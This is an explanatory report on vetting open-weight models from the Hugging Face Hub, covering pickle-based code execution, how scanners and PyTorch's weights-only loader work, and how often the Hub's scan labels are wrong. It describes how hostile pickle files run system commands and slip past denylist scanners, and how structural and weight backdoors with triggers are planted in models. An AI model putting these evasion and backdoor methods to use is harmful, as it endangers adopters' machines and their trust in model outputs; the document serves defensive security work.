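# Scanning open-weight models on the Hugging Face Hub for backdoors and remote code execution before adoption

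## What an adopter downloads and what a scan examines

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as an AI model whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt. The parameters, also called weights, are large tables of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware. According to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025.

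The Hugging Face Hub (the Hub), run by the company Hugging Face, is the largest public source of open-weight models. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, put the number of models there at around 2.1 million in January 2026, with thousands more arriving daily. An organisation that adopts one copies files from a publisher it may know nothing about. Some of those files can cause remote code execution, which here means that code chosen by the publisher runs on the machine of whoever loads the model. Others can carry hidden behaviour that ordinary use would not reveal. Scanning is the attempt to find either before adoption.

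### What a repository contains

Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder that keeps its whole history under Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. Every change to the folder creates a commit with its own identifier, and one fixed version of the folder is a revision. Any file in it, whatever its type, is a model artifact. jifengwu2k (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, lists what a typical repository holds:

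- a README file;
- `config.json`, with metadata and settings for the model, and a separate file of settings for generating text;
- tokenizer files, which hold the vocabulary and the special markers needed to turn text into tokens, the units the model reads;
- the weights, often in several numbered pieces with an index;
- sometimes, Python files written for this model (repository code).

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is usually used to load these models, splits weights of more than 50 GB across several files and writes an index that matches each parameter to its file, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

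The tokenizer files usually include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Publishers write it in Jinja, a templating language that has loops and conditions and that Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* compares to Python. So even a repository with no Python files may well contain a program.

These files may still not fully describe the model. As jifengwu2k points out, `config.json` does not fully define what the model computes, and the names of the weight tables are only conventions until some code interprets them. For a common design, that code comes from the Transformers library, which the adopter has already installed, but for a new design the publisher has to supply it. Siddiq and colleagues note that if researchers invent a new positional encoding (the method by which a model represents word order) and don't ship the Python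 code with the weights, every user has to rebuild the architecture by hand. Their worked example is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration. Repository code is therefore not a sign of bad intent, and an adopter who refused all of it would give up some important models.

Weights come in several formats, and the three most relevant here are pickle, safetensors and GGUF. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and it stores instructions that Python carries out when someone opens the file. Safetensors stores only numbers and their descriptions. GGUF is a single-file format for running models locally. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle "code-based" and the other two "data-based". It reports that 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 still contained pickle-based models, including some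 from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A data-based format removes a risk partly by leaving things out. Safetensors stores weights but not the architecture, which must come from the library or from code in the repository. According to the VIPS teaching pages, a single GGUF file contains the architecture settings, tokenizer, chat template and weights. Someone who downloads only a GGUF file therefore also gets a chat template, perhaps without noticing.

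In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools that restore a complete model and are advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. They conclude that no file format guarantees safe loading. Their result concerns complete-model formats and is not evidence of a flaw in safetensors, but it does show that knowing a file contains only data is not enough to establish what the software reading it will do.

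### Loading, step by step

A user of the Transformers library can start loading a model with one line of code. Loading and then using the model involves five steps, and the publisher's content can take effect at different steps.

1. **Fetch the files.** The library downloads them from the Hub or reads a local copy. Nothing runs yet, but the publisher can change the repository between one download and the next, so a scan result holds only for the revision that the scanner examined. Users can request a fixed revision by its commit identifier, and Hugging Face recommends this for models with their own code.

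2. **Build the architecture.** The library reads the configuration, selects the matching model class and creates a skeleton: the layers and operations, without the trained numbers. If the class is in the repository and not in the library, Python has to run the publisher's code. It does so only if the user has switched on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. From then on, Siddiq and colleagues explain, the code has the same privileges as any other Python program on that machine.

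3. **Fill in the weights.** The library copies the trained numbers into the skeleton. It takes safetensors files where the repository offers them. If it opens a pickle file without restrictions instead, any instructions inside run at this moment.

4. **Format the prompt.** The chat template converts the user's messages into one sequence of tokens, with control markers that show who is speaking. The markers differ between models, even between two that developers trained further from the same base, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. Users thus have good reason to keep the publisher's template, and a hostile template could add text that the user never typed.

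5. **Generate.** The model continues the sequence, token by token. A hidden behaviour in its structure or its weights can act only here, since it needs an input to respond to. Repository code that defines the model's operations is also still running.

A model that loads without a problem may therefore still be malicious. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TMT 300*, an entry in the security company's database of model threats, makes the same distinction between malicious code that runs when the model is loaded and malicious code that runs only once the model is in use.

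The person who controls a model's files may not be the publisher the adopter has in mind. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. An attacker can copy a harmless model, change its code and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker can also hijack a trusted maintainer's account, which makes its download count and verified badge misleading. Or an attacker can tamper with the files after they leave the Hub, for instance on a mirror site or in the cache on the user's own disk, while the original stays clean. A scan of the Hub's copy can't detect this last kind of tampering, so the adopter has to scan the files that will actually be loaded, or at least compare them with the Hub's copy.

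### The four things a scan can look for

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. The ATLAS entry *Manipulate AI Model* lists three ways to tamper with a model: changing its weights, modifying its architecture, and embedding malware that may run when someone loads it. It makes sense for an adopter to divide the malware further by location, because code inside a weights file runs when the file is opened, while repository code needs the user's permission. Chat templates, which are small programs distributed with the weights, belong with the repository code. This gives four targets: the weights, the architecture, code inside the weights file, and repository code.

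| Target | Where it sits | When it acts | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the weights file | Instructions in a pickle file | On opening the file | The adopter's computer |
| Code or templates beside the weights | Python files; the chat template | Python files on loading and in use; the template at each prompt | The computer; the text the model reads |
| Structural backdoor | The model's operations | When a trigger appears in the input | The model's output |
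| Weight backdoor | The learned numbers | When a trigger appears in the input | The model's output |

A trigger is the word, phrase or condition that activates a backdoor. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* describes a structural backdoor, in which an attacker inserts a small separate network into the model's chain of operations to change its behaviour for certain inputs. To create a weight backdoor, which needs no added part, the attacker can train the model on poisoned data, fine-tune it further or edit its weights directly, according to MITRE's *Poison AI Model*.

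The targets are independent. A poisoned model in safetensors format contains no hostile code for a scanner to find. MITRE's *Embed Malware* notes that a model with malware in its weights file may still work as expected. Good answers are therefore no evidence that a model's files are clean.

### Two meanings of "backdoor"

To a malware analyst, a backdoor is a way into a computer. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its security glossary as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system and, more narrowly, as a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port. Hostile code in a pickle file could install such a program.

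Machine-learning researchers use "backdoor" to mean a learned response to a trigger in the model's input. NIST (2025), in its guidance on attacks against machine learning, describes backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger. The earliest example it gives is BadNets, from 2017, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Microsoft, announcing its own research on detecting such backdoors, describes the language-model version as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears. This kind of backdoor doesn't give an attacker access to the computer. Its harm depends on what people or other software do with the model's output.

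Commercial scanners may use "backdoor" to mean something other than a learned trigger. In Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, an "architectural backdoor" is a parallel path from input to output in a model saved in ONNX, a format that stores the model as a graph of operations. Finding no such path doesn't show whether the weights have learned a backdoor. NIST also discusses architectural and learned backdoors under the same heading. "No backdoors found" could thus mean no malware, no parallel path or no learned trigger, so the adopter needs to know which of these the scanner looked for.

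### Inspecting files, running the model and red teaming

A file scanner inspects model artifacts without running them, and it can do much more than search for suspicious words. DITTO, the pickle scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works through a file's instructions in order. When an instruction would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO records the operation instead of performing it, so the analyst can see what the file would do.

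The alternative is to load the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from anything valuable, and watch what happens. Qin and colleagues also did this. They loaded some files in an isolated container to find out whether those files used pickle at all, and a sandbox run helped them show that a file labelled malicious in an earlier dataset was benign. However, they excluded one existing tool from their comparison because it opens a possibly malicious pickle before analysing it, which they considered unsafe on a local machine. Running a file gives direct evidence of its behaviour, but only during that run, so it would miss code that waits for a condition the run doesn't meet.

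Red teaming is a different kind of test, in which people act as attackers. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* explains that red teaming an AI system extends to the behaviour of the model itself. For a language model, this largely means using hostile prompts to try to extract dangerous answers or get it to ignore its instructions. A poor result is a reason for concern because it shows that the model is easy to misuse, but it isn't a sign of tampering. Nor does a good result show that the files are safe, because malicious code in a pickle file would have run before the testers entered their first prompt.

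Red teaming can find a weight backdoor only if somebody happens to include the trigger or something close to it. Microsoft observes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and its detector works by searching for likely triggers. The detector needs access to the model files and also has to run the model on many inputs, so it is not a file scanner in the sense above, although Microsoft calls it a scanner.

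### How to measure a scanner's errors

Three figures describe how well a scanner performs. Scanning coverage is the share of files for which it completes its analysis and returns a verdict. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hostile models that it passes. Qin and colleagues calculate both error rates only over the models that the scanner analysed, so a scanner can have low error rates even if it fails to analyse many models.

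In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 single-file models, 975 are harmless and 25 are hostile. The scanner returns a verdict on 820 of them, 800 harmless and 20 hostile, and fails on the other 180.

- Coverage is 820 / 1,000, or 82%.
- It flags 40 of the 800 harmless models, a false positive rate of 5%.
- It passes 2 of the 20 hostile models, a false negative rate of 10%.

The scanner has raised 58 alarms, 40 of them false. Even with a false positive rate of 5%, most alarms are mistaken because harmless models far outnumber hostile ones, and someone has to check each alarm. The false negative rate understates the risk because it excludes five hostile models that never received a verdict. If the adopter treats "no verdict" as "no problem", 7 of the 25 hostile models (28%) get through. Blocking every model without a verdict would stop those five but also hold up 175 harmless ones.

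## Code hidden in weights files and how scanners find it

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models found on the Hub use pickle, a format whose instructions run when the file is opened. PyTorch, the main framework for developing models, also saves weights in pickle by default, so adopters can't treat the format itself as a warning sign.

### How the pickle machine works

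Python's pickle module contains a small virtual machine, a program that runs its own set of instructions. It reads the instructions in a file in order and keeps its working data on a stack, where items are added and removed at the top. Some instructions put data on the stack, while others take items off, process them and put the result back. At the `STOP` instruction, the machine returns the top item to the program that opened the file.

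This is harmless with plain data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows the file Python produces when it pickles a short string. The file has five instructions: two set up the reading, one puts the string on the stack, one saves it for later use and the last is `STOP`. None of them fetches or runs anything.

A model is harder to save because it consists of objects whose classes belong to libraries. A pickle file can't contain a class or a function, only the name of one that exists on the loading machine. Pickle therefore has instructions for finding functions and using them, and Qin and colleagues sort the security-sensitive ones into three groups:

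- **Import.** `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` take the name of a module and the name of something in it, and put that function or class on the stack.
- **Invoke.** `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Other instructions in this group create an object from a class or restore an object's saved state, which can also run code.
- **Alter.** Instructions such as `SETITEM` and `APPEND` change an object that already exists, for example by adding an entry to a dictionary.

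Library authors need this flexibility. A Python class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves an object of that class, and calls the function with those arguments when it loads the file. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a toy library for tensors, the multi-dimensional tables of numbers that make up a model's weights. Its `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads the numbers from a file and builds the tensor. But pickle can't distinguish a function chosen by a library's author from one chosen by an attacker, so it will call either.

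### A harmless file and a hostile one

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), a file saved with PyTorch is normally a ZIP archive. The weights are in separate entries, and one entry, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle instructions for putting them together, so the part that can run code may be a tiny fraction of a multi-gigabyte file.

The table compares a file that holds a single tensor with one that runs a command on the user's computer. It leaves out some bookkeeping, such as creating the dictionary that holds the tensor.

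| Step | Harmless file | Hostile file |
|---|---|---|
| Import (`GLOBAL`) | Fetch PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor | Fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system |
| Add arguments | The location of the stored numbers and the tensor's shape | The text of a command |
| Call (`REDUCE`) | PyTorch builds the tensor | The operating system runs the command |
| Alter (`SETITEM`) | Store the tensor under the name "weight" | Not needed |
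| End (`STOP`) | Return the dictionary | Return whatever is on top of the stack |

The two files use the same instructions to import and call a function, and differ only in the function's name and arguments. A scanner that flagged every import followed by a call would flag essentially every PyTorch model, so scanners have to check what the file imports.

The command in the hostile file runs before loading reaches `STOP`, so the program can't prevent it by rejecting the result. An attacker can also place the hostile instructions in front of a real model. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the added code ran first and the loader then returned the original data intact. The added code was Python source stored as text, which a built-in function ran. An attacker can therefore put a whole program in a pickle file, even though the format can't store a function.

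Qin and colleagues describe files that import one of Python's own objects and change it, so that a later instruction fetches a different function than it normally would. The dangerous function's name need not appear in any import instruction, so a scanner that only checks a list of imported names can miss it. To catch this, a scanner has to track what earlier instructions have changed.

### Lists of bad imports and lists of good ones

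Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, but it doesn't cover pickle exploits. Hugging Face also uses Python's `pickletools` module, which reads pickle instructions without executing them, to extract the imports from every pickle file uploaded to the Hub. A scanner then needs a rule for judging those imports.

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, mainly checks files against a denylist of imports that raise an alarm. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads a file byte by byte, as if it were text, and searches for signatures of unsafe code. It rates each finding at one of four levels, from low to critical. The method is fast and gives a specific reason for each alarm, but it misses anything that isn't on the list.

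Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that a complete denylist would have to cover every dangerous import in virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. The security company uploaded a test file to the Hub with an import that would let an attacker substitute a different model from the internet, and no scanner there flagged it. Kellas and colleagues found the same weakness in ModelScan. Of the nine hostile files it missed in their tests, five used functions absent from its list and three brought in further code while loading.

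Trail of Bits' own tool, Fickling, uses an allowlist, which names the only imports that do *not* raise an alarm. To qualify as safe, an import has to meet four conditions:

1. It can't run code or lead to code being run, in any form.
2. It can't read or set the attributes of objects.
3. It can't import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already loaded.
4. It can't start another round of unpickling or similar loading, even indirectly.

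The company's engineers examined the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on the Hub and put the harmless imports on the list. Most of the files used the same few imports, so a short list covered them. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, though, because the clean files came from public Hub repositories, like the files used to build the list, and the engineers made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean ones.

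Qin and colleagues found, in contrast, that Fickling flagged nearly all harmless models. They blame a default allowlist that permits little beyond a few built-in types. The two tests probably used different allowlists, so a Fickling result is hard to interpret without the settings. The version also matters, because a bug in versions before 0.1.12 caused Fickling to skip its allowlist check altogether, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55705* (2026). Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14535* traces the bug to two checks that each worked alone but interfered with each other.

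PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, combines a list of safe imports with a list of dangerous ones and also flags imports it doesn't know. picklescan's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* shows a typical report, which names the dangerous import and the file inside the archive that contains it. This approach makes an unfamiliar import less likely to pass unnoticed, but somebody then has to work out what the import is for. Kellas and colleagues did this for a popular language-tagging model that the Hub had marked as needing attention. They concluded that the model was harmless after reviewing the file's operations by hand and reading the source code of the library that made it, which few adopters will do for every warning.

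### Why the name of an import is not enough

`getattr` is a problem for all of these lists. This standard Python function takes an object and a name and returns the part of the object with that name, and many harmless models use it. JFrog (2025), a software security company, gives the example of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. A YOLO file may use `getattr` to fetch `forward`, the method that the model's detection component uses to process an input. Qin and colleagues found another harmless model that used `getattr` to look up named training settings.

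`getattr` can also fetch `os.system`, the Python function that runs system commands. The import is then identical to the one in the YOLO file, and only the arguments and later instructions differ. JFrog describes malicious use as rare. A denylist will flag harmless YOLO models if it includes `getattr` and miss the attack if it doesn't. An allowlist built on Trail of Bits' conditions has to reject `getattr` because it reads attributes.

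JFrog's scanner tries to settle such cases by examining the code. Like other scanners, it first identifies embedded code. It then extracts the code, decompiles it into something close to readable source, converts the result into a standard form that shows how the code uses each function, and discards findings with a harmless explanation. For the YOLO file, the evidence is a single line in which `getattr` fetches `forward` from the detection class, so the scanner discards the finding. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's tool was added to the Hub because code inside a weights file is not always malicious. Qin and colleagues' DITTO also judges imports by how the file uses them, but it uses a language model to reach the verdict.

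Parsing the code should be better than matching names, since it uses the same evidence and more. But it also requires many more judgements about what is harmless, and JFrog's account, which is partly an advertisement, doesn't include the rules behind them. Parsing also can't reveal what isn't in the file. JFrog describes a model on the Hub that passed other scans but, when opened, fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. The scanner can flag the function that fetches the second model, but the harm depends on the contents of another repository, which its owner could change after the scan. JFrog's remedy is a separate product that blocks the second download.

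### Restricting what the loader may do

An adopter can also open a file with a loader that refuses dangerous operations, instead of trying to predict what the file will do. This is safer in one respect than scanning, because the loader applies its rules to the file it is opening, while the file a scanner checked may differ from the one that is later loaded.

PyTorch's version of this is its weights-only mode, which Kellas and colleagues date to PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022. The loader will call only the functions needed to rebuild ordinary tensors and some basic types, and it can't import anything new while reading the file. The mode's source file, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, lists the permitted items, including the tensor-rebuilding functions and Python's ordered dictionary. The harmless file in the table would load, but the hostile one would stop with an error at its first instruction,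 before the command could run.

Weights-only mode became the default in PyTorch 2.6. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that the old default was inherently unsafe because a pickle file can import and run arbitrary functions, and it cites an attack by an intern at ByteDance. The developers had warned users of the change since version 2.4 because they knew it would stop some existing files from loading.

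Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's weights-only mode would reject. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month. When PyTorch rejects a file, its error message lists two options: turn the restriction off, or add the missing function to the allowlist. The message includes advice to do either only if the user trusts the source, but adopters are often still trying to find out whether they can.

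Some libraries make this choice for the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns weights-only mode off in its own loading code because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Having PyTorch 2.6 or later therefore doesn't guarantee that the mode is on. A PyTorch environment variable can force it on for every call to PyTorch's loader, even if a library turns it off, but Flair's models will then probably stop loading.

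The restricted loader has had flaws of its own. PyTorch's developers fixed one, CVE-2025-32434, in version 2.6.0. According to a discussion on their forum, the fix stops weights-only mode from passing a file to a different PyTorch loader. A more recent flaw affected the default mode itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader did not properly check some pickle instructions or the recorded sizes of stored data, so a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. The developers fixed this in version 2.10.0. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists the flaw as first published on 27 January 2026 and includes an assessment from three days later that recorded no exploitation.

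Such an attack is much harder than naming a system command in a pickle file, so weights-only mode is still a large improvement. But an adopter who relies on it needs PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. PyTorch also states that the mode doesn't protect against denial of service, where a file makes the program crash or exhaust its resources, and that memory corruption may still be possible.

### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

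Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more harmless models than PyTorch's fixed list allows. They reasoned that a model made with a given library should need only the functions that rebuild that library's objects. The library's source code is public, so a program can list those functions in advance without examining the model.

PickleBall starts from the class of the model the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class until none are left.

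The result is two lists, one of things the file may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. The separate call list matters because the import list can be very broad. For sentence-transformers, a library for comparing the meanings of texts, PickleBall permitted 1,087 imports but only 61 calls. The models in the test used five imports and two calls.

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and continues loading. An error occurs only if something later tries to use the stand-in. This lets a benign model load even if its file contains unneeded training details, while preventing malicious functions from running.

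In tests, PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84 malicious models. Of 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, PickleBall loaded 201 and failed on 51 (20.2%), whereas weights-only mode failed on 95. A load counted as a success only if it raised no error and the model gave the same output on a test input as it did with the ordinary loader.

The failures were concentrated in a few libraries. Weights-only mode loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none of the 95 models from the other four. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95 but failed on two models that weights-only mode could load. Of its 51 failures, 44 came from two YOLO libraries. The researchers attribute these to files that refer to the same components by inconsistent names. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models were in the sample, and an adopter who uses none would probably see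 far fewer failures.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but earlier researchers' scanners had already found 82 of them on the Hub, so the test is weak evidence about attackers who design a file with PickleBall in mind. Such an attacker would have to do harm using only permitted functions, by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave the question open. PickleBall also takes some work to use, because they had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before it could analyse them.

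PickleBall increased loading time by a median of only 1.75%. It took a median of 14 seconds to produce the lists for a library, and it has to repeat this only when the library changes.

### Why safetensors removes the risk

Safetensors avoids the problem because the format has no instructions. A file starts with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions, and it can also hold free text about the model. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

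To load a tensor, the library looks up its entry and reads the bytes between the two positions. For example, a tensor with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers has four numbers of four bytes each, so its entry must span exactly 16 bytes. The library can check this and reject a file if the size doesn't match. The format has no equivalent of `GLOBAL` or `REDUCE`, so a publisher can't name a function for the loader to call. A scanner only needs to confirm that the file is valid safetensors, without judging anyone's intentions.

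The library that reads the files could still contain a mistake. To check, Hugging Face and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an audit from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) records two weeks of effort in March 2023, and the report by Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, followed in May. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that, given the results, all three organisations could move towards making safetensors their default format for saved models.

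The two-week audit in 2023 covered only the safetensors library, not the models published in the format or the programs that use the weights after loading. It also doesn't cover later changes to the library. The main argument for safetensors is its design, which leaves very little for an attacker to exploit. The format has also become mainstream. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reports that the PyTorch Foundation became its host in April 2026.

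A repository with safetensors weights can still contain pickle files. Publishers often keep an older pickle copy of the same weights. Kellas and colleagues also found modified versions of DeepSeek-R1 and other large language models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. An adopter who needs only the safetensors files can avoid downloading the rest.

### Load-time code in other formats

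Keras, the machine-learning library whose "safe mode" had some of the flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found, lets developers put arbitrary Python functions inside a model as Lambda layers. It stores these functions as compiled code in text form. JFrog points out that many legitimate models contain Lambda layers and that some scanners flag all of them as suspicious without examining the code. *ScanMe / Models*, a scan report from Protect AI's commercial scanner, rates the presence of a Lambda layer as "suspicious" and malicious code inside one as "unsafe", so an adopter who sees only the "suspicious" rating still doesn't know what the layer does.

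Keras files have also exposed users to unsafe pickle loading. HiddenLayer's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw, published in October 2025, in a Keras component that wraps PyTorch models. The component turned off weights-only mode when it called PyTorch's loader, so PyTorch's safer default gave no protection.

Joblib files are common with scikit-learn and similar classical machine learning libraries. Joblib builds on pickle, so opening a joblib file can run code, as with pickle files. ModelScan covers joblib files, but PyTorch's weights-only mode doesn't protect against them because a different loader opens them.

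Archives create two further problems. First, model files may be ZIP or TAR archives with pickle data inside, and a scanner that unpacks an archive differently from the framework that will load it may miss the instructions that run. Qin and colleagues tried seven such files on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the three could analyse any of them. Second, the name of an entry in an archive can include a folder path, and an unpacking program that doesn't check the path may write a file outside the intended folder, possibly over a program that the user will later run.

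Even descriptive data can run as code if the software that reads it handles it unsafely. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found several libraries that ran text from a model's metadata as code when using it to choose which components to create. Popular models on the Hub depend on these libraries. The company told the vendors in April 2025 and had found no malicious use of the flaws by that December. A pickle scanner would have found nothing in such a model, because the flaw was in the library on the user's machine.

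## The Hub's scan labels and how often scanners are wrong

The Hub scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Results can take a few minutes to appear. Hugging Face runs two scanners itself and also shows results from three outside services.

| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file | Known malware |
| PickleScan | Pickle files | Dangerous or unknown imports |
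| Guardian, from Protect AI | Files in public repositories | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Model files and their configuration files | Embedded code, judged by how it is used |
| VirusTotal | A file's fingerprint only | Earlier detections of an identical file |

The Hub added outside scans from Guardian in October 2024, from JFrog in March 2025 and from VirusTotal in October 2025, so "it passed the Hub's scans" means different things depending on the date.

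Two of the five scanners probably add little protection against hostile pickle files. ClamAV originally didn't cover them. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced an updated engine with detection for AI models, and it scans every public file on the Hub. But *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) found that ClamAV 1.5.1 flagged only 3.8% of 79 hostile pickle files from the Hub, and 26.8% of the hostile files that Kellas and colleagues had collected for PickleBall. The Hub's own installation may use different detection rules.

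VirusTotal combines the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) presents its arrangement with the Hub as a way for users to see risks before they download a file. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero (2025) explain that when someone visits a file's page, the Hub compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, with VirusTotal's records. It doesn't send the file for analysis. A file that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal has no record, and changing a single byte gives a file a new hash. In tests by Ohayon and colleagues, the same kind of lookup identified 7.7% of the hostile files.

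### What the labels mean

The Hub's pickle scan has three results: "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". "Safe" means the scan found nothing to flag. "Caution" most likely corresponds to PickleScan's middle rating, for imports on neither its safe list nor its dangerous list. "Unsafe" means the file contains an import on the dangerous list. The Hub shows the imports next to each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones, so a reader who knows some Python can check the reason for a warning. Hugging Face warns that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, that the scan isn't foolproof and that users are responsible for checking files themselves.

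The Hub also combines the scanners' results into one label for the file. Digregorio and colleagues found that this label is the most severe one that any scanner gives, so one scanner's error is enough to mark a harmless file as unsafe. They also found the Hub showing "Safe" for a file format that none of its scanners supported, where the label meant only that no scanner had flagged the file.

A file may also have no label. According to Hugging Face, it could be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or the scan could have failed. Waiting should resolve the first two cases but not a failed scan, and an attacker may design a file to make the scan fail.

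None of these labels stops a download. If a scan marks any file as unsafe, the Hub displays a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older report, states that the Hub usually flags such models without removing them, which leaves the risk with the user. Protect AI offers automatic blocking only to its paying customers.

People who download models from the command line may never see the warning. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who worked this way asked how to get the results before downloading. The answer was to request them separately through the Hub's API, which can return them along with the list of files. An organisation that automates downloads has to build in that request and decide what to do when there is no result.

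Publishers have trouble with the labels too. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, found warnings on several of its models, including one that rates the severity of software vulnerabilities. It was fairly sure this was a mistake and asked how to report it in *Unsafe classification and false-positive*. Another user didn't know of a formal procedure but pointed to the documentation, which gives an email address.

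### How many models carry a warning

By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. If each of those models had its own repository, Guardian had flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned.

Guardian flags any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the publisher's intention, because attackers can make malicious code look innocent. The total can therefore include a harmless Keras model with a custom layer as well as a model that steals passwords. Protect AI's post doesn't give a number of confirmed attacks.

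The policy is defensible because an adopter who wants no unexpected code at all would want to know about both models, but it also makes the warning common. In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on the Hub marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users were learning to ignore the label.

### Labels on popular models

Qin and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how reliable the labels are. They studied 10,023 recent repositories, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Together, the repositories contained 10,125 files with one of 13 extensions that can indicate pickle data.

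The Hub had a valid pickle-scan result for 8,859 of the files. It labelled 5,840 of them (65.9%) "safe", 2,998 (33.8%) "caution" and 21 (0.2%) "unsafe". The researchers examined the other 1,266 files themselves and found that 685 were pickle. In total, 9,544 files in 929 repositories used pickle, and the Hub had no valid result for about 7% of those files. One file without a result belonged to an IBM model with 2.6 million downloads a month.

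The 929 repositories are 9.3% of the sample, but pickle is still common among new files on the Hub. Ohayon and colleagues counted files across the whole Hub and report more than 1.3 million new pickle files over two quarters, against about 900,000 new safetensors files. The two results are compatible because a repository that uses pickle often contains many pickle files (about ten on average in Qin and colleagues' sample), and less popular repositories may use the format more. The 9.3% is probably the more relevant figure for an adopter choosing among well-known recent models.

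Qin and colleagues then read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found none malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` harmlessly. The researchers also found nothing malicious in the 685 pickle files without a result.

They did not do the same for the 5,840 files labelled "safe", so the study can't show how many malicious files the Hub passes. It also doesn't show that an "unsafe" label is always wrong, because crude malware is unlikely to turn up in repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month. For popular models, though, none of the "unsafe" labels was a true alarm, and the "caution" label covered a third of all files, far too many for most organisations to investigate one by one.

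### JFrog's figure of 96%

When JFrog's scanner joined the Hub, the company announced that it "eliminates 96% of current false positives". Later in the same post, JFrog says that more than 96% of the models pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on the Hub were false positives. The second figure measures how often the existing warnings were wrong, and it doesn't show that JFrog's scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives.

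Other researchers' data support the second figure. Ohayon and colleagues put the share of wrongly flagged files at about 98%, and they cite an earlier study in which researchers checked flagged files by hand and found none that tried to run hostile code. Qin and colleagues found that all 21 of 21 alarms were false, which also fits. If 96% of "unsafe" labels were false, a random sample of 21 would contain no true alarm about 42% of the time (0.96²¹ ≈ 0.42).

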